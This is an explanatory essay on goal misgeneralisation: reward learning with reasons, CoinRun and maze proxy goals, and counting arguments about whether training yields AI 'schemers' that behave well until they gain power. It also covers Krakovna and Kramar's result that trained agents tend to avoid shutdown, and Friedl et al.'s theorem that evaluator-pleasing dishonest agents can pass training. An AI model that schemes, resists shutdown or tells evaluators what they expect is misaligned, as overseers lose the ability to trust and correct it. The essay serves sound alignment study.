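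A judge can also say which feature matters by giving a reason for each choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) developed ReCouPLe, a method for learning from such reasons, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes in four tasks. During training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in the Push and Place tasks. The judge preferred attempts that used the larger cube, giving "the cube is larger" as the reason. The test swapped the colours.

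ReCouPLe represents both the attempt and the reason as vectors, which are lists of numbers that define a direction. It splits the attempt's vector into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits in the same way:

r = r_along + r_across

Training requires r_along to predict the judge's choice by itself. In the version that did best on these tasks, training also pushes r_across towards being equal for the two attempts, so nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice. Colour could still affect r_along if the network encoded it in the reason's direction, but because the four tasks share one reason, the network would have to encode red as "larger" in some tasks and blue as "larger" in others.

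The next table shows the share of comparisons each reward model got right after the colours were swapped. Both models learned all four tasks together, first from numerical descriptions of the scene and then from images.

| Input and method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, comparisons only | 70.7% | 100% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Numbers, ReCouPLe | 77.3% | 100% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
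| Images, comparisons only | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Images, ReCouPLe | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Reasons helped most with images. The gains with numbers were small, and ReCouPLe did slightly worse than comparisons alone on Pull. The requirement on r_across accounts for much of the benefit. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the four tasks with numbers from 87.8% to 74.5%.

Image models trained on one task at a time scored 16.7% on Pick and 5.3% on Pull, where guessing would give 50%, so they had mostly learned colour. Mixing tasks with opposite colours did not reliably correct this. A model that learned Pick and Push together from images, without reasons, still scored 16.7% on Pick. If a learner can tell the two tasks apart, the goal "red when picking, blue when pushing" fits all of its training data, so combining the tasks does not separate size from colour.

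Models that received no reasons also improved only marginally when Hwang and colleagues gave them more comparisons of the same kind, increasing the dataset for Pick and Place from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. ReCouPLe's accuracy on Pick was 82.0% with 1,000 comparisons and 91.3% with 2,000. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it scored 78.3%, against 54.0% for a model trained on Pick without reasons. But all the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward. People may give incomplete or wrong reasons, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work with those.

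### Moving the coin

Other experiments kept the same features but changed how often they appeared separately in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, varying the share of levels in which the coin appeared at a random place. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced this further.

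The weighted-sum version of CoinRun gives a similar result. If the error tolerance is 0.05 and the coin and wall are apart in 2% of episodes, at most 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35, of the weight can move from the coin to the wall. At least about 0.65 stays on the coin, so an agent with such a goal would still prefer the coin. A neural network trained on pixels is much more complicated than a weighted sum, so this agreement doesn't show that 2% would be enough elsewhere.

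Agents in a maze game needed far more variation. The researchers trained them to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. As the region grew, agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a small region, the cheese was always close to the corner, so heading for the corner still worked.

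Separating features in the test can also reveal which proxy an agent has learned. In the original CoinRun levels, "go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the coin" all led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right every time, as an agent that had learned "go right" would.

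The system also contained a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards. This is direct evidence that the rewards were consistent with more than one goal, though it doesn't show how many.

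### Searching for levels that separate the features

The CoinRun experimenters knew they had to separate the coin from the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require this knowledge. In it, a second program, the adversary, selects the levels in which the agent's regret is highest. In the earlier example, where one red-cross maze in a hundred separates colour from shape, an agent that seeks red things has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret in that one maze is 1. An ideal adversary would present that maze every time, so the agent could no longer score well without changing its goal.

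They prove that this works under ideal conditions. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, that the adversary can choose any level that occurs in deployment, and that the rewards in those levels correctly express the intended goal.

The experiments placed a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards by using keys to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was worthwhile, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and the intended goal, such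 as reaching the cheese, required different behavior. This share ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless levels that separated it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish mazes. Training for much longer on the dish mazes lowered the share needed only slightly. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

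The experiments tested two kinds of adversary. One stores levels with high regret and presents them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both calculate regret from the best possible reward in a level. One version solved each maze to find this value exactly. The other estimated it using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level, which is more realistic because designers can rarely compute the exact value for a complex task.

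When 1% of the corner mazes separated the goals, every adversarial method produced agents that went to the cheese, while ordinary training did not. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. The other combinations failed once such levels became rare enough, and an adversary that only replays stored levels can't use one that has never come up.

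ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. Suppose the best possible result in a level is to open three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one and now opens one every time. Its true regret is two chests, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. This error is especially likely when a level has few chests, because the agent rarely finds the best result by chance.

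The adversary is also limited by the levels it can create. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL sometimes prevented the wrong goal even though the original training levels contained no separating examples. It could prevent an agent from learning to seek the faint edge pattern described earlier only if some change could separate the pattern from crosses. Without such a change, an agent that sought the pattern would have no regret in any level the adversary could choose.

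## Does a larger set make the intended goal less likely to be learned?

With five features that always agree in training, more than a billion goals fit the red-cross mazes. That count alone doesn't determine the chance that the agent learns the intended goal, "cross", which also depends on how likely the agent is to end up with each goal. The simplest assumption, that all the goals are equally likely, puts the chance below one in a billion, but it also implies that the agent can't generalise at all. Other assumptions give very different answers, and researchers disagree about whether any of them describes how real systems learn.

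### From a count to a probability

Let w(g) be the weight that the learner's prior gives to goal g. If the learner ends up with one of the goals in the consistent set V, in proportion to their weights, then

P(intended goal) = w(intended goal) / Σ w(g)

where the sum covers every goal in V. The size of V determines only how many terms the sum has. With shape and colour, four goals fit. Equal weights give "cross" a probability of 1/4, but if "cross" has a weight of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, its probability is 97%.

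A counting argument, which goes directly from the number of goals to the probability, gets the direction right in the common case where an added feature leaves the relative weights of the old goals unchanged. In that case, any new fitting goal with a positive weight makes the intended goal less likely. The size of the drop depends on the total weight of the new goals. If a billion new goals together hold 1% of the weight in V, the intended goal loses 1% of its probability.

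Adding a feature can also change the relative weights of the goals in the set. When Tien and colleagues gave their reward model the ready-made feature "scratched", it learned the intended goal more easily, even though the feature added no new information.

Even if all fitting goals are weighted equally, the probability of learning exactly the intended goal can be a poor guide to behaviour, because many goals behave identically in deployment. If deployment includes u feature combinations that were absent from training, the share of fitting goals that gets all of them right is 2^(−u), or half when u is 1.

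### Equal weights make every new situation a coin toss

For any feature combination that doesn't appear in training, such as the blue cross, half of the fitting goals mark it as wanted and half as unwanted, because each fitting goal has a counterpart that differs only on that combination. If all fitting goals have equal weight, the probability that the agent wants a blue cross is therefore exactly 50%.

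More data about other combinations doesn't change the probability that the agent wants an unseen one. Suppose an agent with five yes/no features has seen 31 of the 32 possible combinations, and every cross among them earned a reward while no ring did. If the last combination is a cross, the probability that the agent wants it is still 50%.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies this reasoning to a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data contained 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The network generalised to new problems, so its training can't have resembled such a draw.

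Networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to express them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network that scored 98.5% on the test. The bad networks were often close to the good one in their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, but ordinary training did not produce them.

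Belrose and Pope add that wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, if their starting values and learning rates are scaled appropriately. A larger hypothesis class therefore needn't make learning less reliable. But this evidence concerns wider networks with the same inputs, and an added input feature can introduce a proxy that extra width would not.

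### The count depends on the vocabulary

Someone who rejects equal weights over all functions might instead put equal weights on a narrower class, and the answer then depends on which class they choose. The table again uses the five agreeing features.

| What a goal can be | Goals that fit | Probability of "cross" under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A single property | 5 | 20% |
| Any group of properties required together | 31 | 3.2% |
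| Any function of the features | 1,073,741,824 | About one in a billion |

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this problem to a geometry paradox about the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

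The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the choice of words causes a similar problem for learning from examples. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for the emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

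Neither "green" nor "grue" is simpler on purely logical grounds. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman argued that people should prefer predicates that have been used in many past predictions, so the preference depends on history.

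The red-cross mazes allow a similar redescription. Call an object "matched" if it is a red cross or a blue ring, and "mismatched" if it is a blue cross or a red ring. An agent that knows an object's colour and whether it is matched can work out its shape, so these two features carry the same information as shape and colour. If a goal can name only one property, the goals that fit are as follows.

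| Vocabulary | Goals that fit | Probability of "cross" under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | "Cross", "red" | 1/2 |
| Matching and colour | "Red" | 0 |
| Matching and shape | "Cross" | 1 |

The goal "matched" never fits the training data, because both training objects are matched and only one gives a reward. Replacing the shape feature with the matching feature removes the intended goal from the class without removing any information from the representation.

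If a goal can be any function, all three vocabularies give the same four fitting goals, so renaming the features makes no difference. But weighting all functions equally prevents generalisation. Weighting a narrower class equally can allow it, but then the feature names affect which goals look numerous.

Similarity has the same weakness. The physicist Satosi Watanabe presented his proof of the "ugly duckling theorem" in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). If every set of feature combinations counts as a predicate, any two different combinations share the same number of predicates. With n combinations there are 2^n predicates, and 2^(n−2) of them are true of both members of any pair. An ugly duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, unless some predicates matter more than others.

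Two shapes and two colours give 4 combinations and 16 predicates. Four of these are true of both a red cross and a blue cross, and four are true of both a red cross and a blue ring. Counting shared predicates therefore gives the agent no reason to treat the blue cross as more similar to the red cross than the blue ring is.

When similarity is measured by counting shared predicates from a short list, it depends on which predicates are listed. If the list contains only "cross", "ring", "red" and "blue", a red cross shares one predicate with a blue cross and one with a red ring. If we add "has four arms" and "has a centre point", which are true of all crosses and no rings, the red cross shares three predicates with the blue cross and still one with the red ring. The two added predicates are redundant, but they make shape seem more important than colour.

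### The argument about scheming

The best-known counting argument concerns systems far more capable than a maze agent. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming must want something quite specific to score well, such as gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these long-term goals could give it a reason to behave well until it has more power. More schemers than non-schemers fit the training data, so on this argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

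"Seek red things" fits the training data because red objects accompany the reward in the mazes. These goals can fit even if paperclips never accompany the reward, because the model's own planning leads it to perform well in training. The argument therefore applies only to models that can plan in this way. According to Carlsmith's report, the model must also understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the training episode, and believe that performing well now will help it or other AI systems gain power.

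Carlsmith does not rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which goes directly from the count to the probability. He compares it to predicting where Bob will eat by counting restaurants. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he will go, even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training may likewise favour one whole class of models over another.

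He also shows that a huge ratio can be easier to overcome than it looks. If schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1, and each training step can halve the number of goals under consideration, 100 steps would cancel the ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if something in training distinguishes the two groups. If both earn the same rewards throughout, any selection has to come from the learner's prior or from differences in the resources they use, such as the extra computation that scheming may require.

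Carlsmith is persuaded instead by a looser version, the hazy counting argument, though he calls it "unprincipled and informal". The argument is that many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training won't produce it. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar motive.

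Belrose and Pope reply that the looser version fails in the same way as the strict one. A network can also fit its training data in many ways that fail on new examples, yet trained networks usually generalise. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their comparison shows that "many ways" is weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't establish such a low number. To do that, they need evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they suggest some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith replied that such evidence is worth presenting directly, because it would matter even if counting gave people an initial reason to worry.

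### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and others replied in comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that the overfitting comparison counts the wrong things. They think a counting argument should count programs or settings of a network's parameters, many of which can produce the same function.

Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. A rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits that can have any values without changing what the program does, so that rule has 2^80 versions. A rule that takes 50 bits has only 2^50. If all possible memory contents are equally likely, the shorter rule is 2^30 (about a billion) times as likely as the longer one.

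This way of counting explains the addition network. A general method for adding numbers takes far fewer bits than an arbitrary list of 100 million answers, so it has far more versions. Defenders of counting can accept that networks generalise and still argue that unintended goals have most of the weight. One commenter argued that if training picked the simplest possible goal, that goal would almost certainly not be the one the designers wanted.

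Another commenter asked what counting contributes. Counting gives the right probability of losing a lottery because every ticket is equally likely to win. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, its bias is very probably close to 0.6, even though most conceivable values are far from that. A defender replied that one can still count if one weights each item by its relative probability. That is the weighted sum given earlier, so at this point the two sides agree about the formula but disagree about the weights.

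Program length doesn't determine the weights either, because a rule can be short in one programming language and long in another. Belrose and Pope point out that a short description implies a high probability only if likely rules have short descriptions in the chosen language. To choose a language for that reason, one must first decide which rules are likely. For a neural network, the weights depend on how its parameters are initialized and how training changes them, and a count of programs is at best a model of that process.

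One commenter pointed to CoinRun agents that learned to seek the coin after training with it moved in 2% of levels, even though astronomically many strange rules also match those levels. This is good evidence against giving every consistent goal equal weight, though in other mazes the levels that separate the intended goal from the alternatives had to be more common. A defender of counting arguments replied that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, which CoinRun agents cannot do. The defender accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if scheming is not a realistic possibility.

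### Does selection make the count irrelevant?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments with a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible arrangements of amino acids in a protein, note that only a tiny fraction function, and conclude that evolution could not have found them. This wrongly treats evolution as a random draw, when natural selection favours arrangements that work.

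This comparison is effective against an argument that counts all possible goals, because training removes the ones that earn low rewards, but it is less effective against an argument that counts only goals that fit the training data. A working protein helps an organism more than a useless one does, whereas the goals "cross" and "red" earn the same reward in every training maze. Carlsmith similarly explains that his argument already grants that training will find a high-scoring model.

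In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter granted that no description of the possible goals is uniquely correct, but argued that goals friendly to humans are a tiny fraction under almost every description, unless someone builds in a lot of specific information to favour them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, but evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. The author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but said it weakens the further the count is from how developers train systems.

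Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. They argue that a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour, so spreading probability evenly over goals makes no more sense than spreading it evenly over behaviours. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly every small dark dot is a fly, "catch flies" and "catch dark dots" lead to equally successful behaviour, and Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine which goal the frog had. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

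That removes the problem only while flies and dark dots occur together. If someone moves the frog to a place with many dark pellets, its behaviour depends on which feature it responds to, whether or not anyone calls that a goal.

### A goal drawn at random from the set

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar use an explicit weighting in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that the trained agent's goal is a random member of the consistent set, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They then prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, an agent that can accept or avoid shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it.

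A small example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others, and none of the ten appeared in training. If the goal assigns each outcome an independent random reward from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/10.

The training data barely affect this calculation because they contain no information about the ten outcomes. The result comes from treating unseen outcomes as interchangeable, the numerical counterpart of the coin toss. The weights only have to stay the same when the rewards of unseen outcomes are swapped; they don't have to be exactly equal.

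A learner that generalises from features would usually break this symmetry. Suppose it has earned rewards for following many kinds of instruction, and its prior favours a goal that rewards following instructions in general. Shutting down on request is also following an instruction, so it would probably receive a high reward under that goal. A prior could also favour staying on even more strongly than the symmetric one does. The theorem assumes a random draw, so its relevance to a particular system depends on how closely training resembles one.

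### A theorem about what training may produce

Friedl and colleagues reach a conclusion about unintended goals without assigning probabilities. Their theorem concerns an AI system that answers questions, some of which its evaluators can't check. They ask whether training can guarantee that the system is honest, meaning that it gives the answer it considers most likely to be true.

In one of their examples, a system is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label is right. After training, the system is given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same rewards in training but give different answers on this code.

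The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training strategy does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training. The strategy may then produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's answer rather than one that answers honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove this by constructing the two objectives and showing that they have the same optimal policies in training but diverge in a situation where the evaluator is wrong.

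A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know", even if one is much more likely than the other. The theorem therefore applies both to a strategy that produces the dishonest agent once in a million runs and to one that produces it almost every time. It shows that good performance in training alone can't guarantee honesty. Estimating the probability of a dishonest agent would require a prior, just as turning a count into a probability does.

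For the same reason, the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on the number of rivals. One is enough, so the conclusion still holds if added features raise the number of fitting goals from two to a billion. Developers can avoid it by removing every rival that diverges seriously, or by using a strategy they know won't select such a rival, for example because of the strategy's prior.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for cases where the system can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training. Under certain conditions on the environment, every optimal agent is then dishonest. This result needs no prior either, because honest answers sometimes lose reward in training, so honesty no longer fits the training data.

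## What does the learner's prior over feature combinations decide?

When several goals fit the training data, the learner's prior determines how probability is divided among them. Adding a feature may change almost nothing or reverse the outcome, depending on how much probability the prior gives to the goals that use it. A prior that favours small numerical weights spreads a goal over all the features that agree in training, with larger shares for features that have larger numerical values. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, the intended goal can keep 97% of the probability after a thousand rivals are added if the rivals have long descriptions, or 11% if their descriptions are shorter.

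### Bayes' rule over goals

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal g after the learner has seen training data S:

P(g | S) = P(S | g) · P(g) / P(S)

Here P(g) is the prior weight of g, P(S | g) is the probability of seeing these rewards if g is the true goal, and P(S) is the same for every goal. If the rewards contain no errors, P(S | g) is 1 for a goal that fits all the data and 0 for any other goal. The probability of a fitting goal is then its prior weight divided by the total prior weight of all fitting goals, as in the previous section's formula.

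Training data can't change the ratio between the weights of two goals that both fit it. If "cross" starts with ten times the weight of "red", it still has ten times the weight after a million mazes in which every cross is red and every ring is blue. A single maze where a blue cross earns a reward of 1 rules out "red", even if the prior favoured "red" by a million to one.

If an added feature leaves the relative weights of the old goals unchanged, let R be the total weight of the new fitting goals divided by the total weight of the old ones. The intended goal's probability falls from P to

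P / (1 + R)

One new goal with as much weight as all the old fitting goals together makes R equal to 1 and halves the probability.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) applied this form of Bayes' rule to small neural networks that learned yes/no functions of seven yes/no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so training on 64 of them leaves 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) functions that fit. They defined a network's prior as the probability that random parameters produce a given function. They estimated it from 100 million random settings and found that it falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K measures the function's complexity.

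They then changed the prior while keeping the architecture and data the same. Drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution weakened the preference for simple functions. The altered networks still fitted the training data perfectly but made many more errors on new inputs when the target function was simple. Both versions did poorly on very complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues also tested larger hypothesis classes by raising a ceiling on the complexity of the functions allowed. Once the ceiling exceeded the complexity of the correct function, raising it further steadily increased the error of a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data. The error of the network with the stronger preference for simplicity hardly changed, because its prior gave the additional functions so little weight. Neural networks don't apply Bayes' rule; they learn by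 gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce error. But in these experiments, the Bayesian calculation predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned.

### Small weights and redundant features

Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting weighted sums, penalises a goal by the sum of its squared weights. With a very small penalty, it selects the goal that fits the data with the lowest such sum, known as the minimum-norm solution. This is equivalent to assuming a prior in which each weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on 0, with the same spread for every feature. Under that prior, the minimum-norm solution is the most probable fitting goal and the average of all the fitting goals.

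Suppose m features agree throughout training. When the agent earns the reward of 1, feature i has the value a_i, its scale, and otherwise it is 0. In the simplified CoinRun, the coin feature might be 0 or 1 while the program happens to record the wall as 0 or 2, which gives scales of 1 and 2. A goal with weights w_i fits the training data if

Σ a_i w_i = 1

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how small the penalty can be:

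1 = (Σ a_i w_i)² ≤ (Σ a_i²) · (Σ w_i²)

The sum of squared weights therefore can't be less than 1/Σ a_i². It equals that minimum only when the weights are proportional to the scales, so w_i = a_i / Σ a_j². Feature i contributes a_i w_i to the reward of 1, which makes its share of the goal

a_i² / Σ a_j²

If m features have equal scale, each accounts for 1/m of the goal. If the coin has scale 1 and the wall has scale 2, the coin accounts for 1/5 of the goal and the wall for 4/5. If the agent later has to choose between them, it goes to the wall.

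The wall gets the larger share because a feature with larger values needs less weight to produce the same reward. A goal based on the coin alone needs a weight of 1 and has a penalty of 1. A goal based on the wall alone needs a weight of 0.5 and has a penalty of 0.25. The minimum-norm goal puts a weight of 0.2 on the coin and 0.4 on the wall, for a penalty of 0.2. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio the same.

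These scales can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the unit of measurement. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature's scale by 100 and its square by 10,000. Analysts often rescale all features to the same variance, which removes this dependence but gives every perfect proxy the same share as the intended feature.

Adding more proxies of equal scale reduces the coin's share of the weight further. If four proxies agree with the coin in training, the coin gets 1/5 of the weight, and when all four later separate from it together, they outweigh it by four to one. But an added feature can also strengthen the intended goal. Suppose the learner has only coin and wall features, each with half the weight, and then gains a feature for the sound of the coin being collected. The wall's share drops to 1/3, and as long as the sound still accompanies the coin in deployment,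 the two together outweigh the wall by two to one. A second proxy and a second sign of the coin would each add one dimension to the set of goals that fit the training data, but they would have opposite effects on behaviour.

*Harmless interpolation* derives the same formula for a learner that fits regularly spaced measurements with waves of different frequencies. Some waves have identical values at every measured point, much as a spinning fan can appear to stand still under a strobe light. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) calls the true feature's share its survival factor. If the true feature has scale a₀ and the others have scales a₁, a₂ and so on, this is

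1 / (1 + (a₁² + a₂² + …) / a₀²)

Suppose the true feature has a scale of 1 and the proxies have scales of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The squares of the proxies' scales never add up to more than 1/3, so the true feature keeps at least 75% of the goal however many proxies the learner gains. If every proxy has a scale of 1, the true feature's share falls towards zero as the learner gains more of them. The paper emphasises that any advantage for the true feature must exist before anyone collects training data.

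Extra features can also reduce the harm from random errors in the training rewards. When a learner fits such errors exactly, the minimum-norm solution spreads them over all the features that agree. With equal scales and ten times as many waves as measurements, noise adds a tenth as much prediction error as it would with equal numbers of each, but the true feature's share is also only a tenth. According to the paper, gradient descent reaches the same solution from suitable starting weights, so a learner can have this prior even without an explicit penalty in its training.

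### A prior that favours short descriptions

Another common prior gives a goal described in ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Suppose the intended goal takes 5 bits and is the only goal that fits the training data. Its weight is 1/32. Adding a feature then introduces a thousand rivals of equal length.

| Length of each new rival | Total weight of the rivals | Probability of the intended goal |
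|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.00095 | 97% |
| 15 bits | 0.031 | 51% |
| 12 bits | 0.244 | 11% |

The number of fitting goals rises from 1 to 1,001 in every row. If each of N rivals is b bits longer than the intended goal, their combined weight is N/2^b times the intended goal's weight. A thousand is about 2^10, so a thousand rivals that are each 10 bits longer have about the same total weight as the intended goal. A single rival that is 5 bits longer would reduce the intended goal's probability by about as much as a thousand rivals that are each 15 bits longer.

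Rival goals can lower the intended goal's probability only so far. If no complete description is also the beginning of another, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). A goal that fits the training data and has a 5-bit description therefore keeps a probability of at least 1/32, or about 3%, whatever features the learner gains. Giving all functions equal weight doesn't guarantee any such minimum.

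This minimum holds only while the intended goal's description stays the same length, and adding features can lengthen it. If the learner uses names of equal length for all its features, going from 16 features to 256 adds 4 bits to the description of a goal that names one feature, so the goal loses fifteen-sixteenths of its weight. Goals already competing with it that also name one feature lose the same fraction, so the loss matters only relative to goals whose descriptions grow by a different amount.

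A learner with this kind of preference won't necessarily learn the simplest goal that fits the training data. In the networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, a particular simple function is far more likely than a particular complex one, because a function's probability falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. But the number of possible functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the functions at each level of complexity have about the same total probability.

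### Features that shorten a description

An added feature can also change the description length of a goal that the learner could already express. Suppose two goals fit the training data, an intended goal that takes 15 bits to describe and a proxy that takes 10. The proxy is 5 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, and the intended goal has a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

Now suppose a new feature directly measures what the intended goal is about, which shortens the goal's description to 6 bits. The intended goal then has 2⁴ = 16 times the proxy's weight, and its probability rises to 16/17, or 94%. The ready-made "scratched" feature in Itch Scratching may have helped for a similar reason.

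The feature might also add new rivals. If it adds 100 goals that fit the training data, each 16 bits long, the intended goal still has a probability of 86%. The consistent set has grown from 2 goals to 102, but the learner is nearly 30 times as likely to acquire the intended goal as it was without the feature.

The effect reverses if the feature shortens the description of the proxy. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits to describe and the proxy takes 15, so the intended goal has 97% of the prior probability the two goals share. A feature that shortens the proxy to 6 bits reduces this to 6%. In CoinRun, an agent that sees only the image has to work out how far to the right it has moved. Giving the agent its horizontal position as a number would make "go right" much easier to describe, even if the agent could already compute that position from the image.

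A preference for short descriptions is therefore a poor safeguard when the intended goal is complicated and a proxy is simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite preference for hard problems. It argues that problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple rule that succeeds probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. The researchers used a small network that could learn only simple solutions to detect whether a dataset contained such a shortcut.

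This preference is also risky when the representation changes. In the first example, a learner that rejected every goal shorter than 12 bits would discard the 10-bit proxy and keep the 15-bit intended goal. After the new feature shortened the intended goal to 6 bits, the same rule would discard it too.

### The cost of irrelevant features

The prior also affects how many examples a learner needs before it can ignore features irrelevant to the reward. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares two penalties in logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into the probability of a label. L2 regularization penalises the sum of the squared weights, as ridge regression does. L1 regularization penalises the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

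Ng proved that if a few features are enough to predict the label, the number of examples that L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. For L2, he proved that the number of examples grows at least in proportion to the total number of features in the worst case. A 100-fold increase in features, from 10 to 1,000, only triples the logarithm.

The result for L2 applies to every rotation-invariant method, meaning any method whose prediction never changes when all the training points and the new point are rotated together about the origin. The L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they rank two goals, one with weights of 1 and 0 on two features and the other with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The squared weights add up to 1 for both goals, so they are equally simple under L2. The absolute weights add up to 1 for the first goal and 1.4 for the second, so the first, which uses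 only one feature, is simpler under L1.

A rotation-invariant learner does not favor the features on its list over mixtures of them, so the training data must rule out far more possibilities. Ng's list of such learners includes support vector machines with most kernels and neural networks trained in the standard way, provided that the networks' starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. Decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotation-invariant.

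Ng tested the two penalties with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. The error remained low with L1 even at 1,000 features, but with L2 it quickly approached 50%, the rate for random guessing. L1 also did clearly better with many features when three were relevant, and when every feature carried some information but most carried very little. The proof for L2 shows only that some problems require this many examples for a rotation-invariant method, not that every task with many features does.

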